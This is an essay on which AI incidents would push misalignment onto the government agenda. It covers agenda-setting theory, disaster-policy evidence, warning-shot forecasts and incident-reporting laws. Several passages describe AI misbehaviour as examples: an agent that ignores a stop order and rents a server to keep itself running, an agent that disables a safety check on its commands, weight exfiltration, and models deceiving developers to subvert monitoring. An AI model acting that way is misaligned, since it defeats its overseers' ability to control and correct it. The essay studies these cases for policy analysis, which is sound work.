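# Which AI incidents would put misalignment on the government agenda

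## What it means for misalignment to reach the government agenda

AI misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and operators did not intend. Many experts consider it one of the gravest dangers of AI, and many expect governments to respond only after something has gone wrong. But AI systems go wrong every day, and most of those failures never get legislators' attention. Since the 1980s, political scientists have studied why only some accidents get officials' attention, and why only some lead to new laws. Their work offers a way to judge whether a given AI incident would make officials treat misalignment as a problem for government to address.

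### Misalignment, misuse and malfunction

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts the harms of AI partly by who, if anyone, intended them. In misuse, a person uses an AI system for a harmful end, as when a hacker has it help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system itself knowingly acts against its developer's intent, for example by giving confident answers that it knows are false but that human checkers accept. In an ordinary malfunction, neither a person nor the system has bad intent. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision) running a power grid might cause an outage by overloading a transmission line that it doesn't know needs maintenance.

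The definition depends heavily on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues admit they stretch. They apply it to a system with a learned, almost instinctive bias, and to one whose training left it convinced that some harmful action is good. Officials will rarely be able to look inside a model and settle what it knew, so a rougher test serves them better. They can check whether the agent failed at its assigned job, as the grid agent did, or succeeded at something nobody set it to do, which would mark it as misaligned.

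A single incident can combine misuse, misalignment and malfunction. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Or suppose a thief tells an AI agent to copy patient records from a hospital, which is misuse. The agent copies them, then ignores the thief's order to stop and rents a server to keep itself running, which is misalignment. Along the way it misreads a file name and deletes the week's surgery schedule, which is malfunction. Newspapers would report all of this as one event, and whether officials then turned to the police, the developer or the hospital's IT department would depend on which part they thought was the cause.

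Whether an incident is classed as misalignment or misuse matters because a remedy for one can worsen the other. A system that reliably does what its user wants will also do it for a user with bad aims. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that this conflict is avoidable in principle. Official categories can add to the confusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote at the request of governments, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, as a malfunction, alongside invented facts and faulty code. A minister who relied on that list could easily mistake the most serious form of misalignment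 for a severe software bug.

### Attention, agenda and law

People who say that an incident would "wake governments up" may mean that it would draw public attention, reach the government agenda or change policy. Public attention is how much notice the press and ordinary people give a subject. The government agenda is the set of problems to which officials are paying serious attention at a given time. Policy change is the adoption of a law, rule or binding order; hearings, letters and bills do not count. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen 2003) measured the three separately for the United States, using counts of *New York Times* stories for public attention, congressional hearings for the agenda and enacted statutes for policy change. Hearings are a sensible gauge of the agenda because the minority party cannot schedule them alone, and a committee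 that takes up one topic has less time for others.

An issue can reach the government agenda without policy changing, as happened in Washington in the autumn of 2026. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), an AFP story, describes a Congress that returned from recess in mid-September to urgent warnings that AI could spin out of control, but with little agreement on whether or how to intervene. On 30 September, a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee held a hearing on "rogue" AI agents. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that members asked how such agents would fuel cyberattacks and how developers could be held liable. The chairman, Republican senator Josh Hawley, promised a bill to make technology firms liable for attacks by AI agents. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability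 for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), this put him at odds with much of his party and with the White House. By the measure of Jones and colleagues, rogue agents had reached the agenda, but policy had not changed and Hawley's bill was still to come.

The step from public attention to the agenda is uncertain too. In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a review for the Brookings Institution, Signé (2026) reports a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and Congress. Schiff found that public attention to AI led policymakers' attention only when people were discussing the economics of AI. Congress did not follow public discussion of AI ethics, even though its own interest in the subject was growing. Misalignment fits neither category neatly, so the finding does not settle how Congress would treat it, but it is evidence against assuming that public worry is enough to put misalignment on the agenda.

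### Kingdon's streams and the policy window

The best-known account of how problems get onto the agenda is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon described three streams that run through government more or less independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists draft and refine proposals, often for years and with no particular crisis in mind. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Advocates whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs watch for these windows and try to attach their proposal to whatever problem has just come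 up.

Having proposals ready before an incident matters more than one might expect. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, gives the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act soon afterwards, and the political right had wanted many if not most of its provisions for years. The commission that was to explain the attacks was not set up until more than a year after them, and it reported in 2004, well after the law had passed.

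Kingdon's account deals mainly with the agenda, and later scholars have split his policy window in two. In the version by Herweg and colleagues that Signé describes, an agenda window joins a problem to a proposal, and a separate decision window opens only if party numbers, vetoes and bargaining allow the proposal to pass. The September hearing fits this version well, because Hawley had a problem and the outline of a proposal but not the political conditions to pass it.

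### Focusing events and the people ready to use them

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, to cover a disaster, a policymaker's personal experience, or a symbol that suddenly catches on, such as the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who has worked on the idea since the 1990s, limits it to disasters and crises. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and rare, causes harm or suggests that harm could come, and affects a particular community of place or interest. The public must also learn of it at the same time as elites do. The last condition matters a lot for AI, because a developer may know of a failure well before anyone outside the company and have time to prepare its account.

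Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell how strongly an event has focused attention until some time has passed; his own work looked at the following two years. His research in the 1990s, as Signé summarises it, found that an event does not open a policy window automatically. The odds depend not only on the event's size but also on whether the public already cares about the field, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. Such groups can send someone to a hearing to cite the event and propose a remedy, and without them an equally bad event can pass with nobody urging officials to learn from it.

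How organised groups respond to an accident can depend on whether it helps their case. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups testified before Congress more often than they had before, and they cited particular spills by name. Oil industry representatives testified less often and spoke of spills in general. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, which did no visible damage and by all accounts killed no one, the nuclear industry readily argued that its layers of redundant safety systems had worked. The oil industry could not make a similar argument about a spill that had left seabirds covered in oil. An AI developer that contains a misbehaving agent before it does damage is closer to the nuclear industry's position, and can present the episode as proof that containment works.

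By late 2026, AI policy had organised advocates with specific proposals. The day before the Senate hearing, Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, urged Congress to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposed a new committee of both chambers to deal with the danger of AI that automates AI research. Two think tank documents do not prove that these advocates had influence, and their opponents are at least as well organised. Signé cites work by Khanal and colleagues on large technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs", able to promote some problems over others, offer their own products as the solution and pay for the lobbying. Several groups would therefore compete from the first day to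 define what an AI incident meant.

### Why policy stays still and then jumps

Kingdon's streams explain change better than they explain the long stretches in which nothing changes. In 1993 Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered a theory of both, called punctuated equilibrium. Its central concept is the policy monopoly, which Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, describes as an institution that controls decisions in some field and an idea, or policy image, that justifies this control. Its members keep outsiders away by presenting the subject as technical, dull or already solved. Senior politicians mostly go along with this because they can take on only a few issues at a time, and to concentrate on one they have to ignore 99 others. Specialist groups handle thousands of questions in parallel, out of sight.

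A policy monopoly breaks down when the people it excludes find a new image of the issue and a new audience, such as a court, a rival committee or the public. More participants bring more scrutiny, which draws in still more participants. This happened to American nuclear power in the early 1970s, when an image of cheap and safe energy gave way to one of risk. By 1974, the close arrangement between the Atomic Energy Commission, whose task was to promote the industry, and a single joint committee of Congress had collapsed. Three Mile Island, which many people blame for the industry's decline, came five years later. Birkland concludes that events can break a deadlock or speed up a trend but do not create new policies by themselves. The view that misalignment is a research problem for AI laboratories to solve is also a policy image. An incident could discredit it, and would do so more easily if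 other people had already begun to.

Because officials' attention is limited, issues move onto the agenda in jumps, even before any vote takes place. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner 2005) starts from the observation that officials have more information than they can use. They fix on one or two indicators and neglect the rest until they no longer can, when ideally they would watch many, weigh each by its reliability and adjust policy a little whenever the total shifted. For example, plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq was available before 2004, but policymakers treated the subject as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse made it urgent.

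To this the rules of government add what Jones and his co-authors call institutional friction. Their simplest version is a single line:

$$R = \beta S - C$$

Here $S$ is the strength of the signal from outside, $\beta$ the benefit of acting on it, $C$ the cost of getting a decision through and $R$ the response. While $\beta S$ is smaller than $C$, nothing happens. Political costs vary with the signal, whereas a fixed cost would only subtract the same amount from every response. They can be high when the signal is weak and fall once it is strong, because some who would have blocked a change join in and push for more than the signal warrants. The paper compares the result to an earthquake, in which friction holds the plates together while pressure builds, and then they slip a long way at once.

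Social Security, the American public pension, was on the government agenda on and off for a decade before policy changed substantially. After amendments in 1939, Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both pressed for expansion, commissions recommended it, and committees in both chambers of Congress held hearings. Members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone, but Congress passed only two very minor adjustments in eleven years. Then in August 1950, Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77% and greatly widened the covered population.

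### Measuring the jumps

One pension law is an anecdote. To test whether government generally moves this way, researchers pool the yearly changes in many areas of policy and examine the shape of the distribution. The usual measure is kurtosis, the fourth central moment divided by the square of the variance:

$$k = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2\right)^2}$$

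A normal distribution, or bell curve, has a $k$ of 3. Distributions with a higher $k$ usually have a tall peak of tiny changes, few moderate changes and long tails of extreme ones.

If a budget stays the same in 98 of 100 years, rises by 10 in one and falls by 10 in another, the mean yearly change is zero. The variance of the changes is (100 + 100)/100 = 2, the fourth moment is (10,000 + 10,000)/100 = 200, and the kurtosis is 200/2² = 50. If the budget instead rose by about 1.41 in half the years and fell by about 1.41 in the other half, the variance, which is the usual measure of variation, would still be 2, but the kurtosis would be only 1. The kurtosis is higher in the first case because all the movement falls in two of the 100 years.

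Jones and Baumgartner also use this measure to show the effect of lopsided attention. They generated 10,000 values for each of five artificial indicators, none of them normally distributed. When they added the five with equal weights, the total was almost perfectly bell-shaped, with a kurtosis of 2.94, as the central limit theorem predicts. When they gave one indicator a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.05 each, the kurtosis rose to 5.65. So if a government responded in proportion to many signals, its responses should form something near a bell curve, even if the shocks it faced were not normally distributed.

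The United States government produces nothing of the sort. Jones and Baumgartner plotted inflation-adjusted yearly changes in budget authority, the legal permission to commit money, across federal spending categories from 1947 to 2003. The typical programme grew by about 4% a year. Most changes clustered tightly around the centre, and a long tail of very large increases ran off to the right. For almost the same data, ending in 2000, Jones and colleagues had earlier calculated a kurtosis of 85.29, and that was after they dropped every change above 1,000%. They set it beside other stages of politics:

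| What Jones and colleagues counted | What it stands for | Kurtosis | Slope of the tail of increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* stories | Public attention | 10.18 | −0.885 |
| Senate hearings | Government agenda | 28.42 | −0.647 |
| House hearings | Government agenda | 29.28 | −0.575 |
| Statutes | Policy change | 23.81 | −0.448 |
| Budget authority | Money | 85.29 | Not comparable |

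Friction should increase down the table, but the kurtosis figures follow that order only roughly, because statutes have lower kurtosis than hearings. Jones and colleagues consider kurtosis too sensitive to a few extreme values, so they also fitted a curve to each tail. A slope closer to zero means relatively more extreme increases, and by that measure news coverage, hearings and statutes are in the expected order. Workman and Thomas (2024) note a continuing debate about how best to measure punctuation in budgets. A more serious problem, which Jones and colleagues concede, is that fads and bandwagons also produce long tails, so the shape of a distribution cannot show how much of it friction explains.

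Still, two points carry over to AI. A long period without binding law on misalignment is weak evidence that none will come, because the theory predicts long quiet periods before sudden changes. The data also show that governments enter new fields abruptly and withdraw from old ones more gradually, so a first law on misalignment could well be large. The theory can't predict when that would happen, since it describes the pattern of many events, as the study of earthquakes does, and can't forecast the next one.

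### Four questions to ask of an incident

For a single AI incident, the theories come down to four questions:

1. Would officials learn of the incident? An event that stays inside a company's own computers cannot focus anyone else's attention.
2. Would it hold attention? It has to compete with everything else on a short agenda, for long enough that advocates can use the window.
3. Would misalignment be blamed? Officials who heard about the invented hospital break-in could spend a year on thieves and never reach the agent that refused to stop.
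4. Would attention lead to law? That takes a ready proposal, favourable politics and enough pressure to overcome the friction that held up Social Security for a decade.

The order reflects which steps depend on which, more than when they happen. Rival groups start arguing about blame in the first days, while reporters are still finding out what happened, and the account that prevails then can determine whether anyone is still paying attention a month later.

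## Starting expectations: how often disasters change policy, and rival forecasts for AI

Before judging a particular AI incident, a forecaster needs a rough estimate of how often disasters change policy. Famous cases are a poor basis for that estimate because historians write about accidents that led to a treaty or a new agency, while few people write about disasters that left policy unchanged.

### What 85 countries did after natural disasters

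Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, compared countries to see whether those that had suffered more frequent or more severe floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazards then did more to reduce disaster risk. They measured policy using the Hyogo Framework for Action, an international programme under which governments scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities. A country's policy change was its average score for 2011–2015 minus its average for 2007–2011.

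Nohrstedt and colleagues measured hazards using a standard international database. They took each country's deaths, people affected, economic losses and number of events in 2007–2011 and divided each figure by the country's long-run average. A country with a score of 2 for deaths had therefore lost twice as many people as usual. Comparing each country with its own past suits the theory they were testing, which holds that exceptional shocks bring reform.

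They found almost no relationship, and the weak correlations were slightly negative. The result held across checks for national income, starting scores, hazard type and four different baselines. Canada lost 15 people to floods and storms, less than half its usual toll, while Australia lost 21, almost three times as many as usual. Neither country's policy score moved by more than 0.05. Japan's economic losses, which included the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear disaster, were 3.4 times its average, and it reported no change. Chile's losses were about 5.5 times its average, and it reported the second-largest improvement, 0.85. The largest, 1.55, was in Swaziland, where hazards had affected fewer people than usual.

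About 74% of the countries reported some improvement, so policy was changing in most places whether or not a disaster had struck. Anyone who studied one of those countries after an earthquake would have seen a reform follow, and could easily have concluded that the earthquake caused it.

The study has weaknesses. Officials graded their own work, and nobody outside verified the scores, which cover only national policy. The scores also measure progress through a checklist rather than count new laws. A landmark act that lifted one of the 22 activities by a full point would raise a country's overall score by only about 0.05. The timing also makes an effect harder to detect, because the hazards and the starting scores come from the same years. If a country had an earthquake in 2008 and reformed in 2009, part of the improvement would already be in its starting score.

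The study is evidence against the common assumption that the worse the disaster, the more policy will change. It can't show that disasters never cause reform, and it doesn't give a rate of reform per disaster. It provides less evidence about attention, which Nohrstedt and colleagues note often surges after a disruptive event.

How far this carries over to AI is uncertain. No company makes a flood, but after a chemical leak, a bank failure or an AI incident, officials can blame a firm and tell a regulator to act. That should make new laws more likely, although the firm can also hire lobbyists to oppose them.

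### Why famous cases overstate the rate

The database that Nohrstedt and colleagues used lists 10,976 natural hazard events between 1970 and 2011. An event could qualify by killing ten people or affecting a hundred. Earlier research on whether such events change policy relied mainly on one or a few cases, and researchers have good reason to choose cases in which policy changed.

The choice of which disasters to study can make reform look far more common than it is. Suppose that 100 disasters occur and ten lead to reform. Researchers write up eight of those ten, because they are interesting, and nine of the other 90. The literature then contains 17 cases, eight of them with reform, which suggests a rate of 47% when the true rate is 10%. Reading more of the literature won't correct the error, because researchers chose those cases in the same way.

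People who write about AI policy return to the same few precedents: Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, the ozone hole, COVID-19, and the attacks of 11 September 2001. These cases can show how a disaster leads to law, but they can't show how often that happens. They also leave out reforms made without a disaster, such as the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty, which governments negotiated before any major disaster had occurred in Antarctica or in space.

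### The forecast that only mass death will move governments

People who work on AI risk use the term "warning shot" for an event short of catastrophe that reveals a larger danger. Many of them think governments will ignore anything that doesn't kill a lot of people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NDTV that the head of one AI company considered a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" the best case, because it would get governments to regulate.

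The reasoning behind this remark appears in Gardels's article *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, from the month in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Russell describes the company heads as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. If one of them stopped work until researchers knew how to control advanced AI, investors would replace that person and rivals would carry on. Russell says Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said they would stop if everyone else did. Only governments could arrange that, and the unnamed executive expects them to do so only after a disaster. He fears that without one, they will stay out until a later and perhaps irreversible catastrophe.

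The remark is second-hand and anonymous, and it comes from someone whose company would be restrained by regulation. A better argument for the forecast is that AI risk is abstract. If a company catches a model copying its own weights, officials may conclude that something odd happened and the company fixed it, but they would find it much harder to see a thousand deaths that way.

Still, deaths are neither sufficient nor necessary for policy change. COVID-19 caused roughly 15 to 35 million excess deaths, but governments have since done surprisingly little of the obvious preparation for another pandemic, such as stockpiling protective equipment or improving the air in buildings. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody, but it led to an overhaul of American nuclear safety rules. Nohrstedt and colleagues also found no link between deaths and reform.

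Sceptics of AI risk don't seem to weigh deaths as heavily as the forecast implies. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock that brought together people who disagreed about the danger. The sceptics put the chance of an extinction-scale AI catastrophe at 0.1%. They said they would raise this to only 0.25% after escalating incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. They would raise it further, to 1%, if evaluators found an AI system that could copy itself and avoid being shut down, even though such a test result would have no victims.

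These figures need careful reading, because a forecaster who expected a disaster to provoke strong regulation would have good reason not to raise the estimate much. Legislators also don't think like forecasters. Still, the answers suggest that what an incident reveals about AI can matter more than how many people it hurts.

### The forecast that no warning shot may be enough

A bleaker forecast is that governments may never respond adequately, whatever happens. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, based this argument on COVID-19. In early 2021 he had advised people worried about AI to practise on pandemic policy by seeking a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous or more transmissible in order to study them.

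In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Soares (October 2022) reviewed the results and judged that advocates had achieved "approximately nothing". This should have been an easier case than AI. The pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and Soares thought that little more than the enthusiasm of a few researchers supported the experiments. Enormous commercial interests back AI, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is harder to follow. He reasoned that if governments failed in the easier case, nobody should count on them to succeed with AI.

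A participant replying to Soares noted that President Biden's Build Back Better plan originally included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, which dropped out as the plan became the Inflation Reduction Act. This participant thought advocates were well connected enough to get the money onto the agenda but too weak to protect it from competing interests. Another participant pointed out that smaller sums still seemed to be getting through.

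The main objection in the discussion below Soares's post came from Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster. He argued that a government can do one thing well and still fail at something easier, and that COVID-19 is only one example. He thought this left perhaps a 10% hope of sane government behaviour on AI. Others offered the slow spread of nuclear weapons as a success that was probably harder to achieve than banning gain-of-function research would be. Kaj Sotala recalled a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them", which would cover chemical weapons and human cloning but hardly AI.

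Defenders of Soares answered that governments would have to do better with AI than they ever have, so their past successes are irrelevant. They argued that nuclear technology depended on scarce uranium and difficult machinery, and that the great powers did not want it to spread. AI, by contrast, makes its owners more money as it grows more capable, and has no clear threshold at which it becomes too dangerous.

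Some advocates of an immediate halt to frontier AI development have since turned the doubt into a set of tests for any proposed warning shot:

1. It is likely to happen.
2. It comes early enough for governments to act on it.
3. It is visceral, so that people notice it.
4. It is sudden, because people get used to gradual harm.
5. It surprises people enough to make them reconsider their beliefs.
6. People attribute it to AI, whether or not they are right.
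7. It turns people against further AI development, where it could as easily make them want more.

An eighth test is whether a well-formed policy is ready, with advocates in a position to promote it. That depends more on the advocates than on the event, so they leave it out when judging particular events. Each of the events they do judge has at least one serious weakness:

| Possible warning shot | In its favour | Where it is likely to fail |
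|---|---|---|
| A pandemic caused with AI's help | Visceral, sudden and unexpected | Investigators may never trace it to AI, and it would be a reason to use more AI in medicine |
| AI in military command | Already in wide use | Secret and gradual, and useful to the armed forces |
| Armed robots in war or policing | Visceral on film | People get used to each step, blame the police or the robot's maker, and welcome machines that spare soldiers |
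| Much better drone software written by AI | Could come early and look like a sudden leap | Generals may want more of it |
| An AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure | Visceral, with AI's role probably easy to establish | Few people would be surprised, and companies would offer AI as the defence |

A recurring problem in the last column is that people can respond to harm from AI by wanting better AI. *Will there be warning shots?*, a companion page to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a terrorist who makes a biological weapon with AI's help. AI companies might conclude that the real danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and ask for permission to rush to build an AI system that can defend against pandemics. The page also argues that a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human, wouldn't make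 a clumsy and survivable mistake, so any warning shot would come from a weaker system and people could dismiss it for that reason.

People can disagree about whether an incident is a warning shot or a minor bug that a company can easily patch. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the essayist Gwern, who objects that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation".

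All five events in the table involve people deliberately using AI for crime, policing or war, so none is a case of misalignment. The poor results are therefore good evidence that a misuse disaster would leave misalignment off the agenda, but much weaker evidence about what would follow if an AI system escaped its operators. A company could still offer more AI as the remedy for an escape, but people would be harder to persuade.

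The forecast also depends heavily on what counts as "adequate". *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* defines a convincing warning shot as one after which more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. COVID-19 would probably fail the equivalent test for pandemics, but it did lead to policy change. Governments revised the international health regulations in 2024 and concluded a pandemic agreement in 2025, although the agreement has no enforcement powers and the United States did not take part. Soares could reasonably call that response inadequate.

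Eli Lifland, another forecaster who replied to Soares, put numbers on the chain. He gave a 75% chance that at least one warning shot would occur, 50% that people worried about AI would have a good plan for it, 35% that they would have the influence to get the plan carried out, and 5% that the plan would turn a doomed future into a flourishing one:

$$0.75 \times 0.50 \times 0.35 \times 0.05 \approx 0.0066$$

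The result is only 0.66%, mainly because of the last factor, the chance that the response would save the world. Without that factor, the chance that a warning shot occurs and a prepared plan goes through is about 13%, or 17.5% assuming a warning shot occurs. Lifland said these are quick guesses, but they show how someone can expect governments to act and still expect disaster.

### The forecast that persuasion can work without a disaster

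Other people think the usual comparisons with oil spills and reactor accidents are misleading. Politicians could wait for those disasters to happen because their own lives weren't at risk, and some preferred to do nothing until the public forced them to act. On this view, a single AI incident could kill everyone, including politicians, and there may be no smaller incident first. Leaders who understood this should respond to AI as they would to a rival power's army massing on their border, before any attack.

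On this account, the obstacle is that most officials either aren't paying attention or have heard misleading things, and advocates can address both. Near misses, public statements by experts and fear for jobs could all help. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, therefore urges governments to prohibit superintelligence now, without waiting for another warning shot. This is advocacy and isn't evidence that governments will do so.

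Nuclear weapons are the favourite precedent. Governments understood how destructive the bomb would be before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament. They couldn't agree on the details, and an arms race followed. So the precedent supports the claim that leaders can take a danger seriously in advance, but it counts against the claim that agreement will follow. The hotline between Washington and Moscow and the partial ban on nuclear tests came only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis was a near miss, so it fits neither the forecast that leaders need no shock nor the forecast that they need mass death.

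The argument also works only on politicians who already believe that AI might kill them. Most people don't form such beliefs by reasoning step by step, and a vivid event may persuade them where an argument has failed. *Preparing for a warning shot* says that governments are often reactive by design and find it hard to justify rules against an unlikely technical danger that hasn't yet appeared. After an incident, advocates can make the easier request that governments respond to a failure that has already happened.

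### The forecast that preparation decides

A fourth group of forecasters gives less weight to the event than to the conditions when it happens. They look for an institution that can convene governments, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, aligned political interests, and a workable remedy. The best evidence for this view comes from two nuclear accidents seven years apart.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 caused a panic, and about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and its cover-up, had opened 12 days before. A presidential commission prompted new rules on operator training and emergency planning. That December the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and compare their performance. The accident had exposed American failures that could be fixed domestically. Foreign governments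 sent observers and studied the reports, but they signed no treaty.

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and its fallout spread across Europe. The Soviet Union admitted to an accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. No treaty obliged a country to warn its neighbours, and the delay showed why one was needed. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had lawyers and nuclear experts, and the Soviet Union was a member. Within five months, governments had concluded two binding conventions, on early notification and on assistance. Plant operators then founded a world association modelled on the American institute created after the first accident.

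The ozone hole is a similar case. Scientists proposed in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, and industry resisted regulation for a decade. By the time researchers discovered the hole over Antarctica in 1985, a United Nations agency had set up a framework for negotiations and the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later.

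This forecast explains the cases better than death tolls do, but it was made after their outcomes were known. With five conditions and a handful of well-known disasters, one can nearly always find a missing condition where action failed. Fukushima had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, but governments produced only a non-binding action plan. The World Health Organization already existed when COVID-19 struck, yet the pandemic agreement took more than three years to negotiate. Perhaps the cause was too disputed, or rivalry between the United States and China was too strong. Both explanations are plausible, but neither was easy to weigh in advance.

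The cases also concern treaties, which are harder to get than national laws. Three Mile Island counts as a failure because it didn't produce a treaty, but it did lead to national regulation without any deaths, which makes it an encouraging precedent for AI regulation by a single government.

### Where a forecaster should start

The four forecasts overlap, and a person could hold parts of several. They differ most clearly in what they predict after two kinds of event:

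| Forecast | After an alarming AI incident that kills nobody | After an AI disaster with many deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Only mass death moves governments | Hearings at most | Binding law, even where nobody had prepared one |
| No warning shot may be enough | Companies patch the fault and carry on | Laws against misuse and more spending on AI defences, but no halt |
| Persuasion can work without disaster | Law is possible, and could come with no incident at all | Law, though an earlier one was possible |
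| Preparation decides | Law where a proposal and an institution are ready | A muddled response where they are not |

Evidence from 2026 doesn't yet clearly favor one of these forecasts over the others. The Senate's September hearing on rogue AI agents shows that the subject can reach the government agenda without mass death. The hearing alone didn't produce a law, as most of these forecasts would predict. A binding law on misalignment before any deadly incident would be strong evidence against the idea that only mass death changes policy. If a deadly incident did lead to a law, the most useful evidence would be whether that law copied a bill drafted before the incident.

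Until then, a careful forecaster should expect that any one AI incident, even a serious one, will not produce binding law on misalignment. It is much more likely to draw attention. Lifland's guesses imply about a one-in-six chance that policy would follow a true warning shot, and most incidents that make the news are far less striking than that. About 5% is a reasonable starting estimate for a widely reported incident, though it is a judgement and not based on a count of past cases.

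Even if each incident is unlikely to lead to law, the chance that at least one in a series does can be high. If 20 such incidents occurred and each had an independent 5% chance of leading to law, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The true figure would be lower, because the same legislature and lobbyists would deal with all the incidents, so the outcomes wouldn't be independent.

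From that starting point, a clear cause and a ready proposal should raise the estimate a good deal. The number of deaths should raise it less than most people would expect, particularly if people can blame a human criminal.

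## First question: would officials learn of the incident?

The 5% estimate applies to incidents that the press reports widely, and a misalignment incident may never receive that coverage. People near a crashed plane or a leaking chemical plant can see that something has gone wrong. But an AI agent can misbehave entirely on its developer's computers, harm nobody outside, and leave traces only in logs that a few specialists can read.

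Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to speed up the company's software tests. A safety check reviews each command before the agent can run it. This slows the work, so the agent switches the check off. Two days later an engineer notices and switches it back on. No data has leaked and no customer has seen anything unusual. Nobody told the agent to touch the check, so this is a small case of misalignment, but a regulator watching the screen would have seen only ordinary text. To recognise the misalignment, someone would need the agent's command history and enough experience to tell a workaround by the agent from a badly configured server.

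The engineer might not recognise it either. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who studies loss of control, notes in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that some behaviour of this kind already appears in working products, where people often dismiss it as "glitches". A company that does recognise it has reasons to keep quiet, because the news could alarm customers and lead to lawsuits. Whether officials hear of it then depends heavily on what the law requires the company to report.

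### What developers must report

California's duty comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
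2. A catastrophic risk comes to pass and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The risk counts only if the model would do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

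Only the fourth category can apply before any harm has occurred. Late in the process, legislators answered the bill's opponents by limiting some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to a September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's four categories of incident almost word for word, but sets a much shorter deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to form a reasonable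 belief that it has occurred.

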